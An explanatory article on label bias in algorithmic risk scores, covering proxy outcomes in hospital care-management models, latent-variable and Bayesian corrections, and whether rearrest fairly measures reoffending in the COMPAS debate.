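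For heart attacks, this means predicting the result of a test for blocked arteries instead of the doctor's opinion. In Mullainathan (2021), testing found a problem in 1.8% of tested patients in the lowest-risk tenth and 52.0% in the highest-risk tenth, so doctors had ordered many tests with little chance of finding anything. But test results exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test. To look for missed cases among untested patients, the researchers examined deaths and other adverse events in the 30 days after the visit.

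Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that label bias has no perfect solution. For some outcomes no better record exists, and an analyst may have to model the error in the available one. Mikhaeil and colleagues did this with the same national health survey. They treated the blood tests as unavailable and adjusted the diagnoses for the effect of health insurance on access to care. Their predictions were well calibrated to true diabetes and better than those of ordinary regressions on the diagnoses. However, nobody can learn the effect of insurance from diagnoses alone, so the method depends on outside information about how often doctors miss cases.

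### When the new label has its own errors

A new label can be fairer than the old one even if it is less accurate, as long as its error rates differ less between groups. Suppose doctors detect 90% of cases in one group and 70% in another, while a test detects 60% in both, and neither ever labels a healthy person as ill. If a score is calibrated to diagnoses, people who score 0.30 have a true risk of 0.33 in the first group and 0.43 in the second. If it is calibrated to the test, people who score 0.30 have a true risk of 0.50 in both groups. With equal numbers of cases in each group, the test misses twice as many as the doctors do, but using it removes the disparity. The scores would still understate true risk, so the institution would need to correct them before applying a cutoff based on true risk.

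A label that sounds more medical can be less fair. The number of chronic conditions depends on who receives a diagnosis, so it may have some of the same errors as cost. Laboratory measures can also have group differences built in. *Advancing health equity* describes how British doctors estimated kidney function with a formula that adjusted the result for people of Black ethnicity. Critics questioned the adjustment because it could affect whether those patients qualified for specialist care or a transplant. A model trained on the adjusted figures would learn the adjustment too.

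Reports of pain vary for other reasons. *Ethnic differences in pain, function, and catastrophizing in South Florida adults*, published in 2025, acknowledges that asking patients about pain only once probably does not capture their overall experience. Such variation creates a disparity only if it differs systematically between groups, for example because members of one group tend to understate their pain.

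An institution's own decisions can also alter the new label. Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of bias in proxy labels, including measurement error and the effect of the intervention itself. They note that enrolling patients in a treatment programme can raise their costs while improving their health. Suppose a hospital switches from predicting cost to predicting health and retrains its model every year. Patients helped by the programme will have fewer flare-ups, so the next model may give lower scores to people like them, even though those people would become ill without help. If one group had received more of the programme's places, the model would understate that group's need more than other groups'.

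### Finding out whether the label is at fault

Changing the label can remove only the part of a disparity that the label caused. A model can also treat groups unequally because it uses its inputs badly, and a hospital may want to know which problem it has before paying for new data. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models, is meant to distinguish the two problems by measuring the model's counterfactual sensitivity and the disagreement left over in the labels.

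The diagnostics worked in a diabetes test where the researchers created one problem at a time. When the model was at fault, the first measure rose from 0.282 to 0.398 and the second stayed at its normal level. When they added noise to the labels, the second measure rose from 0.104 to 0.187 and the first did not rise.

They worked badly in harder cases. In 48 runs with both problems, the system attributed the disparity to the model in 21 and to the labels in 27. In another 48 runs, the disparity came from the model, but the system found no material disparity in 36 and attributed it to the labels in the other 12. A hospital that trusted those 12 results would have bought better labels when the fault was in the model. Obermeyer and colleagues knew which outcome the software predicted and could compare it with patients' health, so they did not have to infer the cause from the score's behaviour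 alone.

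## The case for combining several imperfect measures

A hospital that switches from predicting cost to predicting the number of chronic conditions still relies on a single measure, which may have its own errors. A score that is fair on this new proxy can be unfair on others, such as blood pressure. In *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes*, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2021) therefore recommend collecting several imperfect measures of the true outcome and using a statistical model to infer it from what they have in common.

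### How the model infers health

Psychologists have long used such models to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as ability. A student's answers on a maths test depend partly on ability and partly on other things, such as luck. If students who do well on one question tend to do well on the rest, the shared pattern is better evidence of ability than any single answer.

Boeschoten and colleagues apply this reasoning to the hospital data, with eight measures of a patient's health in a given year:

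- the number of active chronic conditions
- blood pressure
- HbA1c, the measure of average blood sugar
- hematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood, which is low in anaemia
- creatinine, which is high in kidney failure
- LDL cholesterol
- total cost
- avoidable cost

One equation predicts health from the patient's records:

Y* = b × X + c × A + noise

Here Y* is health, scaled so that higher values mean worse health. X stands for records from the year before, and A is 1 for White patients and 0 for Black patients. A second equation, repeated for each of the eight measures, describes how health produces the measure:

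Yⱼ = mⱼ + lⱼ × Y* + noise

The number lⱼ, called the loading, is how strongly measure j responds to health.

Because nobody observes Y*, the model also has to assume that the eight measures are independent among people with the same health. If two patients are equally sick and one has unusually high bills, that patient is no more likely than the other to have unusually high blood pressure. Under this assumption, any correlation among the measures must come from health, so the model can use the correlations to estimate health.

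This assumption is doubtful for some of the eight. Avoidable cost is part of total cost, so one hospital stay raises both. A patient who sees doctors often tends to have higher bills and more diagnoses than an equally sick patient who stays away. Some of what the model treats as health may therefore be use of health care, which differed between Black and White patients in the original audit.

To produce scores, the researchers split the data in half and estimate the equations on one half. In the other half, they set every patient's race to Black and predict Y* from each patient's records. Including race when fitting the model stops other inputs that differ between the groups, such as past costs, from absorbing its effect. Fixing race in the prediction gives patients with otherwise identical records the same score. Because the equation is linear, setting everyone's race to White instead would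 shift all the scores by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

### Three scores compared

The researchers could not reproduce the commercial score exactly from the synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, so they built their own cost score from inputs that predicted the commercial score well. The two scores' rankings of patients had a correlation of 0.82. The researchers also built a version of the cost score corrected for race, by including race when fitting the model and holding it fixed when predicting, and a third score that predicted latent health, the unobserved Y*. For each of the three scores, they estimated how many chronic conditions White patients had compared with Black patients who had the same score.

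| Score | White patients' conditions compared with Black patients' at the same score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0.96 fewer | 0.86 to 1.06 fewer |
| Cost, corrected for race | 0.58 fewer | 0.48 to 0.68 fewer |
| Latent health | 0.05 fewer | 0.11 fewer to 0.01 more |

Correcting the cost score for race removed 40% of the gap. The rest remained because the corrected score still predicted cost. The latent-health score removed 95% of the gap.

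A score trained on chronic conditions alone might also have closed the gap, but the researchers did not train one, so the comparison does not show that eight measures are better than one good one. The count of chronic conditions is also one of the eight measures in the model, so, as with the manufacturer's new label, it is not an independent check.

In *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, Kraus and Kern (2024) ran a broader check on the same data. They inferred health from six of the measures, leaving out the two cost measures, and then used each measure to compare Black and White patients who had the same predicted health. The groups matched on chronic conditions, cholesterol and kidney function, but Black patients had higher blood pressure and blood sugar, and the groups also differed on anaemia. The predictions were less accurate for Black patients,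 with a mean squared error of 1.01 against 0.58 for White patients. The measurement model fitted the data well by the usual statistics, so a good fit does not guarantee a fair score. Boeschoten and colleagues object that a single new proxy may leave gaps on other measures, and the same objection applies to this combined score.

### Testing each measure for bias

Researchers can also use a measurement model to test whether a particular measure works differently across groups. Psychologists call this differential item functioning, or DIF. A maths question about baseball, for example, may be harder for students who have never seen a game than for equally able students who have. According to *Algorithms for Measurement Invariance Testing*, a guide for developmental psychologists, DIF results from measuring something less well in some people than in others, which can bias conclusions about them.

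To test for DIF, the analyst adds a term for race to the equation for one measure:

Yⱼ = mⱼ + lⱼ × Y* + δⱼ × A + noise

If δⱼ is zero, equally sick Black and White patients have the same average on measure j. When Boeschoten and colleagues added this term for total cost, the model fitted significantly better, and they estimated δ at 0.198. Because they had taken the logarithm of cost, this means White patients' costs were 21.9% higher than those of equally sick Black patients (e^0.198 = 1.219; 95% interval 18.7% to 25.2%). They then repeated the procedure for the other measures.

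| Measure | δ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 0.453 | 0.364 to 0.541 |
| Blood pressure | −0.262 | −0.320 to −0.204 |
| HbA1c | −0.343 | −0.391 to −0.296 |
| Hematocrit | 0.250 | 0.231 to 0.268 |
| Creatinine | −0.019 | −0.025 to −0.014 |
| LDL cholesterol | −0.235 | −0.317 to −0.153 |
| Total cost (log) | 0.198 | 0.172 to 0.225 |
| Avoidable cost (log) | −0.052 | −0.096 to −0.008 |

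The measures have different units, so the size of δ cannot be compared directly from row to row.

Boeschoten and colleagues describe the sign of δ in two conflicting ways, in both the preprint and the published article. In the text, a positive δ on cost means higher costs for White patients, but a note to the table defines δ as Black patients' deviation from White patients. The text is almost certainly right. If the note were correct, Black patients would cost more than equally sick White patients, but the hospital audit found that they cost less. The article's comparison of the three scores also reports differences as White minus Black. If the text is right, the blood tests also agree with Kraus and Kern's results, in which Black patients had higher blood pressure and blood sugar at the same predicted health.

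The estimate of 0.453 therefore means that White patients had about 0.45 more recorded conditions than Black patients whom the model judged equally sick.

### The dispute over chronic conditions

Mhasawade and colleagues reanalysed the same synthetic records and treated the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased proxy for health, which for a downstream proxy means assuming that δ is zero. The two studies therefore conflict over whether this count is biased.

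That column counts only diagnosed conditions, so unequal diagnosis could easily bias it. Suppose doctors had diagnosed 90% of White patients' conditions and 80% of Black patients'. At the hospital's automatic cutoff, the recorded averages of 3.8 and 4.8 would correspond to true averages of 4.2 and 6.0, a gap of 1.8 conditions instead of 1.0. There is direct evidence of such errors for diabetes, where a model that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained on diagnoses underestimated risk more for Black patients than for White patients.

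The DIF estimate could have explanations other than missed diagnoses. The count gives mild and severe cases the same weight, so if Black patients' conditions were more severe on average, Black patients would have fewer conditions than equally sick White patients even with no missed diagnoses. Or the count could be accurate and the blood tests misleading, if those tests gave higher readings for Black patients at the same level of health. All three explanations fit the pattern in the table, where White patients have more recorded conditions and higher total costs, while Black patients have worse blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol and hematocrit.

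If the count does under-record Black patients' illness, the cost score disadvantaged Black patients by more than the count shows, which strengthens the original audit's conclusion. But the latent-health score looks less successful. White patients had 0.05 fewer recorded conditions than Black patients with the same latent-health score, when equally sick White patients should have had 0.45 more. The White patients must therefore have been healthier, by the equivalent of about 0.50 conditions.

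The same adjustment raises the gap for the cost score from 0.96 to 1.42. The latent-health score then removes about 64% of the gap instead of 95%. This calculation is rough because it combines estimates from two versions of the model and assumes that both count conditions in the same units. If δ had the opposite sign, the latent-health score would have overcorrected, leaving White patients sicker than Black patients with the same score by the equivalent of 0.40 conditions.

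Boeschoten and colleagues concluded that they could make the scores fairer without allowing for DIF. But they judged fairness by the recorded number of conditions, which they had tested and found to be biased.

### Why more measures cannot reveal a shared bias

Each DIF estimate relies on the other measures being unbiased, because the model uses them to identify which patients are equally sick. But none of the eight intervals in the table includes zero, so each test used measures that showed bias in their own tests. The estimates therefore show that the measures disagree about how the groups compare, but not which measures are wrong.

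The equations show that no amount of data can settle this. Suppose we add an amount k to the health value Y* of every White patient, and subtract lⱼ × k from δⱼ for every measure. The two changes cancel:

lⱼ × (Y* + k × A) + (δⱼ − lⱼ × k) × A = lⱼ × Y* + δⱼ × A

Every measure keeps the same value, although the difference in health between the groups has changed by k. Suppose three measures each rise by one point for every unit of illness, and both groups average 10 points on all three. The groups may be equally sick and the measures accurate, or Black patients may be two units sicker and each measure may score them two points too low. Adding a fourth measure with the same flaw would not distinguish these cases.

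Diagnoses and medical bills may share a bias, since difficulty in seeing a doctor can reduce both. Measures from different sources, such as laboratory tests and patients' own reports, are less likely to share an error than measures that all depend on visits to a doctor.

In this model, two patients with the same records but different races differ in expected health by c, the coefficient on race in the first equation. The researchers' score leaves out this difference because they give every patient the same value for race when predicting. Patients of different races with the same score therefore still differ in true health by c on average. The value of c depends on which measures the analyst assumes to be unbiased.

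An analyst might try to avoid choosing by letting every measure relate to health differently in each group. Kraus and Kern explain that this puts each group on its own scale and erases average differences between groups, including real ones. They simulated data in which two groups differed in their costs and costs affected health. When they estimated costs on a separate scale for each group and used them to predict health, the scores became less fair as the difference between the groups grew. A single scale for both groups worked much better, but the simulation generated the measures in the same way for both groups, which favoured the single scale. An analyst with real data doesn't know whether the measures work the same way in both groups.

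Both sides of the dispute thus need at least one unbiased reference point. Mhasawade and colleagues state that their approach requires an unbiased proxy, and they choose the count of conditions. The eight-measure model spreads the same requirement over several measures. This is less risky if their biases run in different directions and partly cancel, but it makes the assumption harder to see and check. A blood test given to everyone in a random sample, as in the national health survey, would be a better reference point than either, provided that a given result means the same thing in both groups.

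### Using outside estimates of the error

Mikhaeil and colleagues take a different approach, which can work with a single flawed record. They build a Bayesian measurement model, in which the analyst describes what is already known about each unknown quantity with a probability distribution, called a prior, and then updates it with the data. If the data contain no information about some quantity, the result depends on the prior. The analyst therefore has to state an assumption about the error that an ordinary regression on the proxy leaves unstated.

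They first work out what an ordinary linear regression gets wrong. Suppose the true outcome and the error in the proxy, U = Y − Y*, follow these equations:

Y* = β × X + noise

U = α × X + γ × Y* + noise

Here α describes how the error varies with the inputs among people with the same true outcome, and γ how it varies with the true outcome among people with the same inputs. A regression on the true outcome would estimate β. Their first proposition shows that a regression on the proxy instead estimates

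(1 + γ) × β + α

(The paper defines the error as the true outcome minus the proxy, but its algebra works only for the proxy minus the true outcome.)

If α is zero and γ is −0.1, every coefficient shrinks by 10% and people stay in the same order. A non-zero α is more harmful. Suppose the only input is group membership, and patients in the second group need $1,000 more care on average than those in the first. Bills in both groups understate need by 10% (γ = −0.1), and the second group's bills are a further $1,800 too low compared with those of equally needy patients in the first (α = −1,800). The regression then estimates that the second group needs $900 less care than the first (0.9 × 1,000 − 1,800 = −900), when it actually needs $1,000 more.

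In the example, the regression understates the second group's need by $1,900 relative to the first group's. The accuracy penalty grows with the square of this distortion. The other two propositions are the results described earlier on correlated mistakes and the accuracy penalty.

### The diabetes test

In the diabetes study described earlier, Mikhaeil and colleagues used this method to correct survey participants' diagnoses for the effect of health insurance. In their model, each person has an unobserved severity of diabetes, which depends on their characteristics. People have the disease if their severity is above zero, but doctors diagnose it only if the severity passes a higher threshold. This threshold is higher for uninsured people, who have less access to doctors, and also varies slightly from person to person. The researchers assume that doctors never diagnose diabetes in someone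 who doesn't have it.

The researchers based the heights of the bars on published research. About 14% of adults had diabetes, and doctors had missed an estimated 16% of cases among insured people and 29% among uninsured people. If 14% of each group had the disease, 11.8% of insured people and 9.9% of uninsured people would have a diagnosis. On the log-odds scale that the model uses for severity, these figures correspond to bars of about 0.21 and 0.38. If we ignore the small personal variation, someone with a 1.5% chance of being diagnosed has a true risk of about 1.8% if insured and 2.2% if uninsured.

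Ordinary regressions on diagnoses underestimated risk more for uninsured people than for insured people, and the measurement model largely corrected this. Its overall accuracy was also similar to that of a model trained on the true outcome:

| Measure | Regression on diagnoses, with insurance as an input | Measurement model | Regression on true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| People classified correctly | 85.8% | 86.2% | 86.1% |
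| People predicted to have diabetes who had it | 57.3% | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| People predicted not to have it who did not | 86.6% | 87.5% | 87.2% |

These gains are small because most people are far from the cutoff that would change their classification. Better calibration matters more for screening, where the cutoff is low and a modest error in estimated risk can change whether someone gets tested.

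The conditions for this test were favourable because the outside estimates of missed diabetes covered the same country and almost the same years as the survey data, and were available separately for the two groups. A hospital may have no such figures for its own patients. If it borrowed the 29% figure but its doctors missed half of uninsured patients' cases, the corrected scores would still understate those patients' risk.

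### When nobody knows the error

The researchers also simulated an example in which the proxy is arrests, the true outcome is criminal behaviour, and neighbourhoods differ in how heavily police patrol them. Arrest data reveal how strongly policing is associated with arrests overall. That association combines the direct effect of policing on arrests with any difference in behaviour between neighbourhoods:

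overall association = direct effect + (policing–behaviour link × behaviour–arrest link)

Suppose the overall association between policing and arrests is 0.30, and the link between behaviour and arrests is 0.4. The direct effect of policing on arrests is then 0.30 if behaviour is unrelated to policing, but 0.10 if the link between policing and behaviour is 0.5. The arrest data fit both accounts equally well. As with the eight measures of health, a real difference between groups and a difference in recording can produce the same data.

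In the simulation, the researchers centred their priors for the two links on the true values, which they knew. The model then predicted behaviour almost as accurately as one trained on behaviour itself, and its errors were unrelated to policing. Its accuracy fell when they gave it wrong values for either link. The policing–behaviour link mattered most for fairness, because a wrong value there made the model systematically overestimate or underestimate crime depending on the neighbourhood.

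Mikhaeil and colleagues doubt that anyone could supply the right value for real crime, since the true crime rate cannot be observed. For such cases they recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the assumed values and reports how much the predictions change. If plausible values lead to very different predictions, the records cannot support a confident claim about fairness on the true outcome.

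## The dispute over rearrest as a measure of reoffending

Researchers who study court risk scores disagree about how much it matters that a score predicts rearrest equally well for Black and white defendants. The dispute arises because no test shows who has committed a crime, whereas a blood test can show how often doctors miss diabetes. Some researchers accept rearrest as a good enough measure of reoffending. Others have looked for independent evidence of how often police catch offenders in each group, or have calculated how much undetected crime would change the conclusion about whether a score is fair.

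### COMPAS passed the check against rearrest

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. It found that, among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* cites a researcher who reviewed work published before March 2013 and could not find any substantial set of American studies on racial bias in such scores.

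Later that year, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed ProPublica's data in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* and reached the opposite conclusion. They tracked new arrests among 5,278 Black and white defendants over two years, and arrests for violent crimes among a subset of 3,967. The table shows the share of each group with a new arrest.

| COMPAS category | Any arrest, white | Any arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black |
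|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 29% | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Medium risk | 53% | 56% | 22% | 27% |
| High risk | 73% | 75% | 38% | 47% |
| All defendants | 39% | 52% | 12% | 21% |

The low-risk category covers scores from 1 to 4, so its 6-point gap may arise because Black defendants tended to score higher within that range. When Flores and colleagues compared defendants with the same score, age and sex, race made no significant difference to the chance of a new arrest. Chouldechova plotted the rearrest rate at every score value and also found that COMPAS came close to satisfying sufficiency.

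The result for violent arrests is less clear. Black defendants had 24% higher odds of a violent arrest than white defendants of the same score, age and sex. Flores and colleagues called this difference insignificant, but their published fit statistics imply that a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. That makes it significant at the usual 5% level, though not at a stricter 1% level.

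Both sides described the data correctly, since a calibrated score generally has unequal error rates when the groups' rearrest rates differ. ProPublica had counted medium-risk defendants as high risk, which gives false positive rates of 22% for white defendants and 42% for Black defendants in the reanalysis. Flores and colleagues objected to this grouping and also counted only the high-risk category, which lowered the rates to 5% for white defendants and 14% for Black defendants. The gap is smaller in percentage points, but the Black rate is nearly three times the white rate instead of about twice.

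Barenstein (2019) reports in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that a processing error inflated the two-year rearrest rate in the dataset by over 24%, though it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. Flores and colleagues used ProPublica's files, so the rearrest rates in the table are probably too high as well.

### The case for accepting arrests

Flores and colleagues write that racial differences in rearrest rates "describe the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system, not assessment bias". That is a fair defence of a score that claims only to predict rearrest. But they also treat Black defendants' higher scores as a sign of true differences in the likelihood of recidivism. That inference holds only if police detect reoffending about equally in both groups.

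In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) argue that arrests for violent crimes are a close enough measure of violent offending. Police have less discretion over a robbery than over drug use or a public-order offence. About 60% of robbery victims describe their attackers as Black, which matches the arrest records. Self-reports of offending show similar racial differences, particularly for serious violence. When an offender's changeable risk factors change, so does the chance of rearrest, which suggests that arrests track behaviour.

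The last argument is weak, because arrests would track behaviour even if police caught one group's offenders twice as often as the other's. The victim surveys are better evidence, since they don't depend on the police. If the racial mix of offenders matches the racial mix of arrests, police must catch similar shares of Black and white offenders overall, but they could still catch different shares of Black and white offenders with the same score.

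Skeem and Lowenkamp tested a different score, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers use. (Lowenkamp worked for the courts office that developed it.) They studied 33,074 Black and white offenders matched on age, sex and type of offence. At the same score, the two groups had very similar rates of any arrest, but white offenders had a slightly lower rate of violent arrest, the measure Skeem and Lowenkamp trust most. The score therefore modestly overestimated white offenders' risk of violent arrest.

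Rearrest also has practical advantages. A court can compare predicted and actual rearrests within a couple of years, but it cannot check a claim about offences nobody recorded. Flores and colleagues add that abandoning scores would mean returning to unaided professional judgement, which decades of research have found less accurate. This is a good reason to compare scores with judges, but it does not show that either treats equally dangerous people equally. Fogliato and colleagues also point out that a crime harms society whether or not it leads to an arrest.

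### Drug arrests in Seattle

The assumption of equal detection looks weakest for drug offences. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to have been arrested for a drug offence. Surveys depend on honest answers, but dishonesty would explain this gap only if respondents of one race hid far more than those of the other.

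Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst (2006), in *Race, Drugs, and Policing*, examined arrests for delivering drugs in Seattle, where 64% of the people arrested were Black. According to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, they used survey data and direct observation to estimate the racial mix of the people delivering drugs. Black people made up a much larger share of arrests than of deliveries. Beckett and colleagues attributed the difference to the police's focus on crack cocaine, priority on outdoor markets, and concentration of officers in racially mixed areas. They found that neither crime rates nor residents' complaints explained these choices.

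*Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle*, a follow-up by Beckett, reports that Black people accounted for 67% of arrests for delivering serious drugs in 2005 and 2006, though most sellers were white. Black people were therefore less than half of sellers, which implies at least about twice as many arrests per Black seller as per non-Black seller. The smaller their share of sellers, the higher the ratio. If they were one third of sellers, for example, it would be about four to one.

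Some sellers may have sold more often than others, so the ratio does not show that police were twice as likely to make an arrest after any given sale. Defence lawyers challenging Seattle's drug arrests commissioned the research on deliveries, according to the Drug Policy Alliance, a group that campaigns against the war on drugs. The lawyers had an interest in the result, although the city's arrest counts are a matter of record. The pattern may since have weakened across the country. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, a 2020 paper co-written by Beckett reported that a decline in drug enforcement was significantly narrowing the gap between Black and white arrests.

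### Speeding, where researchers can see the offence

The evidence on speeding tickets mentioned earlier comes from Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*. They used phone and vehicle data from about 25 million trips by 270,000 drivers in ten American cities. For each police beat, the small area that an officer patrols, they calculated the share of driving time spent at least 15 km/h above the limit. They compared these shares with police records of nearly 800,000 speeding stops.

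People sped about as much in mostly white areas as elsewhere. The correlation between speeding and the share of residents who were not white was only 0.04. Enforcement varied with residents' race, but the direction differed between cities. Under the researchers' model, which adjusts for the amount of driving and speeding in each beat, a beat in Mesa, Arizona, where 75% of residents were not white would have almost three times as many speeding stops as one where 25% were not white. In Houston, it would have about 45% fewer. The average across the ten cities was about 20% more, which was only just statistically significant.

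Such differences can arise from decisions about where to patrol. In each city, areas with 10% of the residents accounted for 56% to 76% of the speeding stops, so moving a few patrols could reverse the racial pattern. Because Cai and colleagues did not know the race of the drivers they tracked, they could not test whether officers treated drivers of different races differently when they passed at the same speed.

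*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used location data for 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. The drivers' phones recorded their positions every ten seconds between 2017 and 2020. According to Beckwith, in *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida*, the researchers matched these data to the state's records of speeding violations and adjusted for location, type of vehicle and other factors. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to get a ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and they paid 23% to 34% more in fines.

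This is close to a direct measure of differential error. If a score predicted tickets equally well for both groups, and nobody got a ticket without speeding, white drivers would speed roughly 24% to 33% more often than minority drivers with the same score.

Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that hostility to minorities explains the gap, because they found no evidence that differences in accidents or repeat offences explain it. The detection rates differ whatever the officers' motives were. But the Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, cautions that the results may not hold beyond Lyft drivers or Florida, and the Houston figures show that enforcement patterns vary between places.

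### Violent arrests vary too, but in the other direction

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tests the belief that violent arrests are a nearly unbiased measure of violent offending. It uses reports that police in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. These reports cover crimes known to the police, including those that led to no arrest, and usually give the offender's race. The paper calculates how often police made an arrest in almost 3.5 million incidents with one offender and one victim, each listed as Black or white.

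| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

For robbery and assault, police were much more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders. Most of this gap comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, where 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In Nashville, where 57% of the offenders were Black, 54% led to an arrest. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so statewide arrest rates for the two groups differed by 20 percentage points. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

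The two-clinic problem also arises between cities. Suppose 40% of a group of defendants in each city will commit one simple assault after release. At these arrest rates, about 22% of the Nashville group and 10% of the Memphis group will be rearrested. A score calibrated to rearrest in each city would rate the Memphis defendants less than half as risky as the Nashville defendants, although both groups are equally likely to commit an assault. Because a larger share of offenders in Memphis are Black, the error would tend to make Black defendants look safer than they are relative to white defendants.

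Fogliato and colleagues discuss two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Departments may also record crimes differently. For example, if some leave out incidents that led to no arrest, their arrest rates will look too high.

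The researchers then adjusted for the weapon, the injury, the victim's relationship to the offender and many other details. White offenders still had 27% higher odds of arrest than Black offenders for robbery, but only 3% to 4% higher odds for assault. The differences for rape and murder were not statistically significant. These figures also vary with the kind of case. When the victim of a simple assault or rape was Black, for instance, white offenders appeared less likely to be arrested than Black offenders. No single correction for race would therefore be right for every kind of case.

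The study covers only crimes that police knew about. In 2019, victims reported about two in five violent crimes, and earlier research suggests that reporting is generally more common when the victim is Black. For most types of violent crime in the data, at least four fifths of cases were between people of the same race, so more frequent reporting could offset some of the lower arrest rate for Black offenders. It could also explain why victim surveys and arrest records show roughly the same racial mix even though arrest rates for known crimes differ.

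The type of crime can affect the chance of arrest more than race does. Police made an arrest in about a quarter of known rapes but more than half of known aggravated assaults. A score trained on violent rearrest could therefore seriously underestimate the risk posed by sex offenders, whatever their race.

ProPublica counted arrests for any crime, including minor offences such as driving with an expired licence. Evidence suggests that such a count misses more drug offending by white people than by Black people, and that the reverse is true for robbery and assault. Nobody has shown which error is larger among the defendants COMPAS scored.

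### How much hidden reoffending would change the verdict

An auditor who doesn't know how far rearrest data misstate reoffending can still calculate how large the error would have to be to matter. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova do this in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They assume that police never arrest an innocent person and that every Black defendant who reoffends is rearrested, so all the defendants who reoffend without being rearrested are white.

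This second assumption is also a simplification, but it can represent a situation where both groups have hidden recidivists and the white group has more. This situation matches the evidence on drug offences but not the later evidence on robbery and assault.

Let α be the share of all white defendants who are hidden recidivists. Some of them, α₁, scored above the cutoff for high risk, and the rest, α₀, scored below it. Write p for the recorded shares of white defendants. Its first subscript is 1 for people with a new arrest and its second is 1 for people labelled high risk, so p₀₁ is the share labelled high risk who have no new arrest. Moving the hidden recidivists to the correct row gives the true shares:

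| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | p₀₀ − α₀ | p₀₁ − α₁ |
| Reoffended | p₁₀ + α₀ | p₁₁ + α₁ |

The true error rates and predictive value follow from this table. (The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate.) If the auditor assumes a value for α but does not know how it divides between α₀ and α₁, each measure has a range:

(p₀₁ − α)/(p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ p₀₁/(p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

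p₁₀/(p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (p₁₀ + α)/(p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

p₁₁/(p₀₁ + p₁₁) ≤ true positive predictive value ≤ (p₁₁ + α)/(p₀₁ + p₁₁)

Each measure is at its highest or lowest possible value when all the people who reoffended without being rearrested are on the same side of the cutoff. For example, the false positive rate is lowest when they all scored high.

In their COMPAS analysis, Fogliato and colleagues set α at 12%, the value at which the true reoffending rate of white defendants equals the recorded rate of Black defendants. The table applies their formulas to the counts that Flores and colleagues published, with medium-risk defendants counted as high risk. The last column assumes that police miss white reoffenders at random.

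| Measure | Black, recorded | White, recorded | White, possible range | White, missed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 42% | 22% | 3% to 27% | 15% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 50% | 38% to 61% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 65% | 59% | 59% to 96% | 78% |

Even if Black and white defendants reoffend equally often and police simply miss more of the white reoffenders, COMPAS still has a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate for white defendants. This holds whichever white defendants police missed. The gaps are therefore not a by-product of unequal rearrest rates, which is how many readers of the COMPAS debate explained them. If police miss white reoffenders at random, the gap in false positive rates grows from 20 percentage points to 27. A white defendant labelled high risk is then also more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with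 the same label, so COMPAS would in effect hold white defendants to a more lenient standard.

The two error gaps cannot both be smaller than they appear, whatever the value of α. In the figures that Fogliato and colleagues use, white defendants have a recorded false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 48%. The false positive gap shrinks only if fewer than 23% of hidden recidivists scored above the cutoff, and the false negative gap shrinks only if more than 52% did. This argument assumes that the records for Black defendants are correct.

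### Calibration can break with few hidden cases

Fogliato and colleagues also asked how many hidden recidivists it would take for COMPAS to fail a calibration test. One common test uses logistic regression to check whether race helps predict reoffending once the score is known. If 7% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, COMPAS would fail this test no matter how they were distributed across the scores. If 4% were, it would fail for some distributions and pass for others.

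These percentages are shares of all white defendants. About 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. If another 7% reoffended without being arrested, police caught about 85% of white reoffenders, compared with 100% of Black reoffenders. If another 4% did, police caught about 91%.

A chi-squared test, which compares the groups separately at each score, is more sensitive to hidden recidivism. COMPAS passes it on the recorded data, with a p-value of 0.49. But it would fail if 20 white defendants, about 1% of the total, were hidden recidivists with a score of 8, where white and Black rearrest rates already differed most. When the researchers allowed no more than about 10% of white reoffenders at any score to be hidden, 30 cases spread over scores of 6, 7 and 8 were enough to make COMPAS fail.

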